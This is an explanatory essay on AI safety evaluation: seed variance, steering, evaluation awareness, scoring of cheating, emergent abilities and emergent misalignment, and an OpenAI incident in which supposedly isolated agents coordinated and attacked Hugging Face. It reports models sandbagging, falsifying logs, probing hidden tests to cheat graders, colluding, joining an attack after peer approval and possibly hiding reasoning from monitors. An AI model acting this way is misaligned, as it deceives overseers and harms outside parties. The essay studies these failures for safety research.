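If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved equally often, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 50. The overall figure of 8% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. Runs of Mythos 5 alone would have produced a figure of 21%.

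The runs also differed in their instructions. In some, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. To measure the effect of the mistake, AISI would have to assign the faulty and correct prompts to runs at random and compare the results.

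The runs were also not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. Miller's correction for grouped questions works because a test like DROP has hundreds of separate passages. It is of little use for one chain of connected runs, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table by an unknown amount.

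A follow-up with an 80% chance of detecting that corrected prompts had halved the rate from 8% to 4% would need about 550 independent runs with each prompt. AISI could hardly carry those out on the open internet, where the agents had already approached real people. A simulated internet would protect the public, but it would also give the models more clues that they are being tested.

### Repeating a run and repeating a training

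All these intervals describe particular sets of weights. A company can use them to learn how the model it has bought behaves, but they aren't enough to support a general claim about a training method, such as that a certain kind of safety training reduces deception. A number called the random seed determines the many random choices made in training, including the initial weights and the order of the examples, so training again with another seed produces a different model.

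In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen measured how different the results can be. They took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies used the same data and differed only in their random choices. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Someone who had trained only one copy could not have told from its standard score where in that range it fell.

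Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2020 for image recognition and several medical uses. Other properties are more stable. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models of five sizes from scratch, with nine new seeds for each size. In 2025 they reported that training mostly went the same way, except in a few outlying runs.

Developers usually train a frontier model only once, because training it again would cost too much. The quiz experiment with o3, for example, used saved copies from one training run. OpenAI has also seen reasoning about tests increase in more recent runs, which makes the increase less likely to be an accident of one seed. But those runs trained other models, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed. Even if five retrainings all lacked a certain behaviour, that result would be compatible with the behaviour appearing in up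 to 45% of retrainings. Most knowledge of variation between seeds therefore comes from small models, and nobody knows how far it applies to large ones.

### Altering a model's internals

Researchers can also change one thing inside the model while it runs. In activation patching, they might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save some of the numbers that one layer calculates. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replace the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the saved numbers carried information about the landmark that later layers used. A difference in those numbers between the two prompts would, by itself, show only a correlation.

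Angell and colleagues made their unsafe copies by another method, steering. Researchers also use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They do this by removing the average difference between the model's internal numbers in tests and in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such interventions changed behaviour that matters for safety.

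Tim Hua and colleagues tried steering on a model they had trained to add optional notes called type hints to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is good evidence that the method can work, because the researchers knew what the model would do outside a test. Nobody has this knowledge of a commercial model to check the results against.

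*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. The result is difficult to interpret, and Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may use its suspicion of a test to recognise misuse, which it would also do when a real user attempts misuse. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to replay real attempts at misuse and measure how strongly the suspicion appears in the model's internals.

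The experiment shows that the altered numbers affect behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that they represent only the idea of being tested. The same direction may also represent something else, such as general suspicion of the user. Researchers can partly check this by making an equally large change in a random direction. If that causes the same misbehaviour, the original result probably came from disrupting the model. A result where altering the numbers has no effect is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may do the same job.

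### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. AISI still cannot tell when its agents knew that their actions affected real people.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had increased during part of o3's training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its alignment might be being tested rose from 2% at the start to 20.6% at the end. This part of training was meant only to make the model more capable and included no alignment tasks. In capability tests, the rate stayed at zero. In a 2026 post, the researchers added that reasoning about graders or monitors of any kind became more common in both types of test. In one test, it increased while the total length of the reasoning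 stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there.

Counting how often a model writes about oversight can miss awareness that it does not write down. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have taught the model to be honest, or to leave its reasons for behaving well unwritten, and OpenAI cannot yet tell which. But in the sandbagging quiz, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

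Li and colleagues questioned models directly rather than relying on their unprompted remarks. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether a user or a grader would receive the output. Each transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that indicated a test. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family.

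Two details of the method affected the scores almost as much as the differences between models did. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues used a separate part of the data to choose up to five questions for each model. The scores also depended on which model had produced the transcript. When six models judged conversations produced by each of the six, all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. Differences between the producing models explained 11.25% of the overall variation in scores. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect.

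The best remedy is to use real conversations produced by models of the same family as the one under test. Where these are unavailable, Li and colleagues rescale the scores for each group of conversations to match that family's. They give the rescaled score a weight of only 10% because some groups are too small to adjust reliably. They describe the result as a pragmatic correction without known error limits. The approach also assumes that models answer the questions honestly, and it measures whether they can recognise a test but not whether they act on that recognition.

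Developers can instead make the test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers, describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. The new model then showed evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The replay is less faithful when the model uses tools, because the original files and web pages may have changed. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned a type of cheating called calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system. A single reply also cannot reveal misbehaviour that develops over a long task.

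### One set of runs, three scores

Someone also has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

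GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any public model that METR had tried with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in a trial submission to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
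|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

One set of runs can produce such different answers because the result depends on how the tester counts cheating. For example, a model might attempt ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester leaves those five out. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore below 30 hours under the first rule and above 30 hours under the other two. The real test had very few tasks long enough to settle the matter, since only five of METR's 228 tasks were for 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

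METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty from the limited data, but not from the choice of scoring rule, which changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

The best rule for counting cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer who needs working software should count it as failure. Someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means might want to count some of it as success, but exploiting a bug in METR's test does not show that the model could do 16 hours of work without cheating. METR points out that cheating may also depend on how the tester words the instructions, so a clearer prohibition might have changed all three numbers.

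Testers can decide how to count cheating before the runs begin, so that nobody can pick whichever result looks best. This works only for kinds of cheating they anticipated. When a model cheats in a new way, somebody has to notice it in the transcripts and decide how to count it after seeing how it affects the score.

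## Why do some behaviours appear only in the whole system?

Behaviour is emergent if no specification of a system's parts describes it and people find it by running the whole system. For example, no specification told GPT-5.6 Sol to hide code in a trial submission, and METR learned that it did so only by running the model. Writers on AI use "emergent" for three different things: a hazard that arises from combining parts that each work correctly, an ability that a larger model shows but smaller ones seemed to lack, and a change in what a model does on unrelated tasks after training on a narrow one.

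### Two correct controllers

Suppose a controller measures the chlorine level in a water tank once a minute. If the level is below 2 milligrams per litre, the controller adds enough chlorine to raise it to 3. Anything above 4 is dangerous. An engineer installs a second controller of the same kind on the tank in case the first breaks. When the level falls to 1, both controllers measure 1 and each adds enough to raise it by 2, so the level rises to 5.

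Neither controller failed. Each added what its specification requires for a reading of 1 and would pass every test on a tank of its own. The hazard came from the spare, which was meant to make the tank safer. An analyst using STPA would find the problem by drawing both controllers in the same diagram.

Safety engineers call safety an emergent property because, as Kroll and colleagues explain, it is simple to describe for the whole system and awkward to describe for the parts. "The level never exceeds 4" describes the tank, but to say whether one controller ensures it, an engineer has to describe everything else that can add chlorine. Kroll and colleagues likewise point out that an AI model's good scores for bias, robustness or alignment do not establish that a system containing the model is safe, because those scores are properties of one component.

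### Stating what each part assumes

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to prove things about a combination of parts without examining all their joint states. The engineer writes down what each part guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The simplest rule is:

If A guarantees G in any surroundings that satisfy E, and B guarantees P whenever G holds, then A and B together guarantee P in any surroundings that satisfy E.

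The original chlorine controller guarantees a level of at most 3 after each dose, assuming nothing else adds chlorine between its measurement and its dose. The second controller breaks that assumption, which an engineer can see by comparing the two specifications before installing anything. One repair is to limit each controller to 1 milligram per litre per minute. They still add chlorine only when they measure less than 2, and together they add at most 2, so the level stays below 4.

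The new proof assumes that each dose mixes through the tank before the next measurement. If mixing takes three minutes, both controllers can dose three times before their readings change, and together they can add 6. The method works only if engineers state every assumption, because they cannot check an unstated one. Kroll and colleagues observe that designers often assume a system has a smaller range of behaviour than it really does.

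Parts of a system often rely on each other, which makes the argument that each behaves correctly circular. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each promises to keep to their own side as long as the other has done so up to that moment. If both start on their own side, neither can be the first to cross, so neither ever does. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published a proof rule that makes circular arguments of this kind valid. Each promise has to depend on what the other driver has done so far, because if each driver promised only to keep to their own side whenever the other was doing so at the same instant, both could cross together without breaking a promise.

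As in runtime assurance, if one part is a large language model, the engineer has to assume that it may issue any request and rely on the parts around it for the safety guarantee.

### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testing a small model won't show whether a larger one will have them.

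Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of score often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the model's expected score is p^10.

| Probability that each token is right | Score if all ten must be right |
|---|---|
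| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, but the score in the right-hand column stays near zero and then climbs. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scores that give no credit for near misses. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when they scored it by the number of wrong tokens. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a harsh score.

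However, an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one for safety. A break-in that needs ten steps does its full damage only if all ten succeed, so raising the success rate per step from 70% to 90% raises the attacker's chance of completing it from about 3% to 35%. Schaeffer and his colleagues give developers a way to predict this rise by measuring single steps in models that still fail at the whole task. The forecast depends on the conditions of use. If an agent that succeeds at 70% of steps may retry each failed step once, its success rate per step becomes 91% and its chance of completing all ten becomes 39%. An agent that retries can therefore seem to have gained an ability when its success rate per attempt has not changed.

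Later work suggests that scoring is not the only cause. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the score gives partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues proposed another cause after training small models repeatedly with different random seeds. On some tasks, most runs either learned the skill or missed it, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. If that share is 10% at one size and 90% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump.

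Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from smaller models. Only 39% of the cases closely followed the expected smooth trend, and small changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. A jump on a graph is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, and a smooth trend so far doesn't reliably show how the next model will perform.

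### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended violence as a way to get money, and others argued for wiping out humanity. No training example contained anything of the kind. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

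The model's rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of supplying it seems to have mattered.

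Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and training that rewarded cheating. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 models with public weights on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They compared every copy with one fine-tuned on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training a little. Only two models became significantly worse with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Bad medical advice affected all 12 models, including the smallest, so the effect may not depend on scale, although the insecure code results suggest that it does. Some of the effect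 of medical advice was to be expected, since reckless medical advice is close in subject to test questions about harm.

Size also failed to predict the effect in a larger comparison by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaved at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, its score was

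(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, one of the smaller models. Both extremes need caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method changed only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may be why so little happened. Each combination also had only one seed.

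The same experiment shows how a test can miss the effect. On Betley's eight questions, the models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Deception rose most in nine of the 13 datasets, but the eight questions were poor at detecting it.

### Can fine-tuning be made safe?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies saved during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave on other tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In five of the seven cases that showed the effect, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill with no detectable misalignment. This does not fully support their conclusion that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with careful training, because they counted a copy as safe if it did not differ significantly from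 the secure-code copy, and a test on a small sample can miss a real difference. When they gave Qwen3-235B adversarial prompts, the copy stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one.

Other remedies have a similar weakness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies used in practice. All three reduced misbehaviour, but some of the remaining misbehaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular kind of context, which could be harmless. A model treated this way can pass the usual test and still misbehave in use.

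Apparent improvements can also be artefacts of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

### Why does the misbehaviour spread?

One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning on harmful answers may strengthen its imitation of a malicious one, which then affects its answers on every subject. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites studies that found patterns in models' internal numbers that fit this explanation, and changed the models' behaviour by altering those patterns. It also cites evidence that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn in training than narrow misbehaviour.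 A model that misbehaves only on coding tasks has to learn both the bad behaviour and a limit on where to apply it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a malicious character. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal numbers for each test prompt lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

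When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. In a separate result, an internal direction caused misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on medical advice made that model's answers worse. Both results are hard to explain if a single malicious character is behind every case.

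The correlation is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest result, though many other layers showed the pattern. The distances rank prompts, which could help a developer choose which to test first, but they don't show how often the model will misbehave on any of them. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question, because each explanation rests on different models and data.

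It is also unclear how much these experiments show about ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an objection by Julian Minder and colleagues that training on a narrow set of examples is unrealistic, because harmless data would dilute those examples in full training. Domingues and colleagues, however, cite a case in which the effect followed from cheating during a developer's production training, with no special set of bad examples.

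### The agents that were supposed to be alone

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

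Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

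The group did things that single agents could not. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, but it could not tell how much the coordination helped overall. During the period METR studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

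METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the internal model, and had to rely on AI agents to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Those agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time.

The incident involved both interaction and generalisation. As METR understands it, the shared service was not designed to keep its users apart. The evaluation therefore relied on isolation that one of its components did not guarantee, as in the chlorine tank case. Ordinary faults also contributed, since the agents exploited previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI believes the agents' communication generalised from training in which agents were allowed to delegate work and talk to each other.

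### What could tests of single agents have shown?

Tests of single agents could have shown persistence on impossible tasks, cheating and probing of forbidden systems, since all three are visible in one agent's transcript. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that such probing had become more common as training went on. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

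A small number of tests would probably have missed the rare first step. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way to reach the others. A test of 1,000 separate agents has less than a 10% chance of including one that does, but among 30,000 agents the chance is 95%. Once one agent finds a way, the agents no longer behave independently, because all of them can use it.

Testing agents alone also leads to wrong conclusions about how they respond to each other. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. In a test without other agents, the stop would have counted as a success. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90%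 joined in.

A tester could have planted a fake message from another agent where one agent would find it, and counted how often that agent complied. Suppose each agent that joins an attack recruits R others on average. If R is below 1, an attack that starts with one agent grows to about 1/(1 − R) agents on average, which is two for R = 0.5, ten for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. If R is above 1, the group can keep growing until no agents are left to recruit. A modest change in how each agent responds can therefore turn a minor incident into a very large one. This calculation treats every agent alike, and it would help only a tester who had thought of communication as a risk.

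The results would also depend on the software around the model, even with the same weights. After the incident, OpenAI measured the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation and found that it could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. In the example above, a 100-fold reduction would lower the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents takes a first step from 95% to 3%.

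OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so they may do worse on the next one. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitoring is also limited more generally, because nobody has the correct answers to compare with while a system is running.

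### When only a simulation will tell

The philosopher Mark Bedau made the idea precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if the rules for the parts and the outside conditions fully determine it, but it can be derived only by simulating the system.

Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells grows, breaks up and sends small shapes across the grid before settling down after 1,103 steps. Someone who knows the rules perfectly still has to run them to learn this. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so by Turing's result no procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will die out.

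Yet we can prove some facts about the game without simulating it. A dead cell becomes live only if it touches live cells, so the live area can spread by at most one cell per step. After 1,000 steps, no live cell can be more than 1,000 cells outside the area where the pattern began. This holds for every pattern, even one whose details nobody can predict.

When a system's behaviour is weakly emergent, engineers can't work out the details in advance, but they can still prove limits on it. For example, an engineer can prove that the chlorine level stays below 4 without predicting when each controller will act. Researchers can also run many simulations and count the outcomes to estimate how often each one occurs.

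Nobody has shown that the agents' behaviour in July was weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It is hard to prove that no shortcut exists, and people often call a behaviour emergent before looking for one. The correlation that Li and colleagues found is a partial shortcut for emergent misalignment, and success rates for single steps are another for some abilities that appear suddenly.

Simulation is also less informative for agents than for the Game of Life, where the same start always gives the same result. One run of a group of agents gives only one of many possible outcomes, so the whole run counts as a single observation. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 runs without a group attack, each with thousands of agents, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in one.

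The table gives what each method of analysis can find for each meaning of emergence, and where it fails.

| Method | Hazards from interaction | Abilities that come with scale | Misbehaviour that spreads from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-level reasoning | Finds conflicting commands and missing barriers. Fails if the analyst does not know that two parts can affect each other. | Can limit the harm from abilities nobody has predicted. Fails if a stronger model can break the barrier. | Can limit the harm whatever the model learned. Cannot identify which training data will cause misbehaviour. |
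| Formal verification | Proves that parts are compatible under stated assumptions. Fails if an assumption is missing or false. | Can verify the software around a model. Cannot predict the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet. | Could in principle cover every input in a stated set. Fails because large models are too big and nobody has a formula for "misaligned". |
| Systematic testing | Finds conflicts when testers run the parts together. Fails if they test each part alone or miss the conditions that matter. | Finds progress on single steps before the whole task succeeds. Fails if the trend changes in larger models. | Finds misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. Fails if it needs a context or question that nobody tried. |
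| Repeated experiment | Measures how often a group misbehaves and which connections matter. Fails when each run of the group is too costly to repeat. | Measures how the chance of learning a skill changes with size. Fails for the largest models, which developers usually train once. | Isolates the effect of the data by comparing matched models. Fails to generalise when results change with the model, seed or format. |
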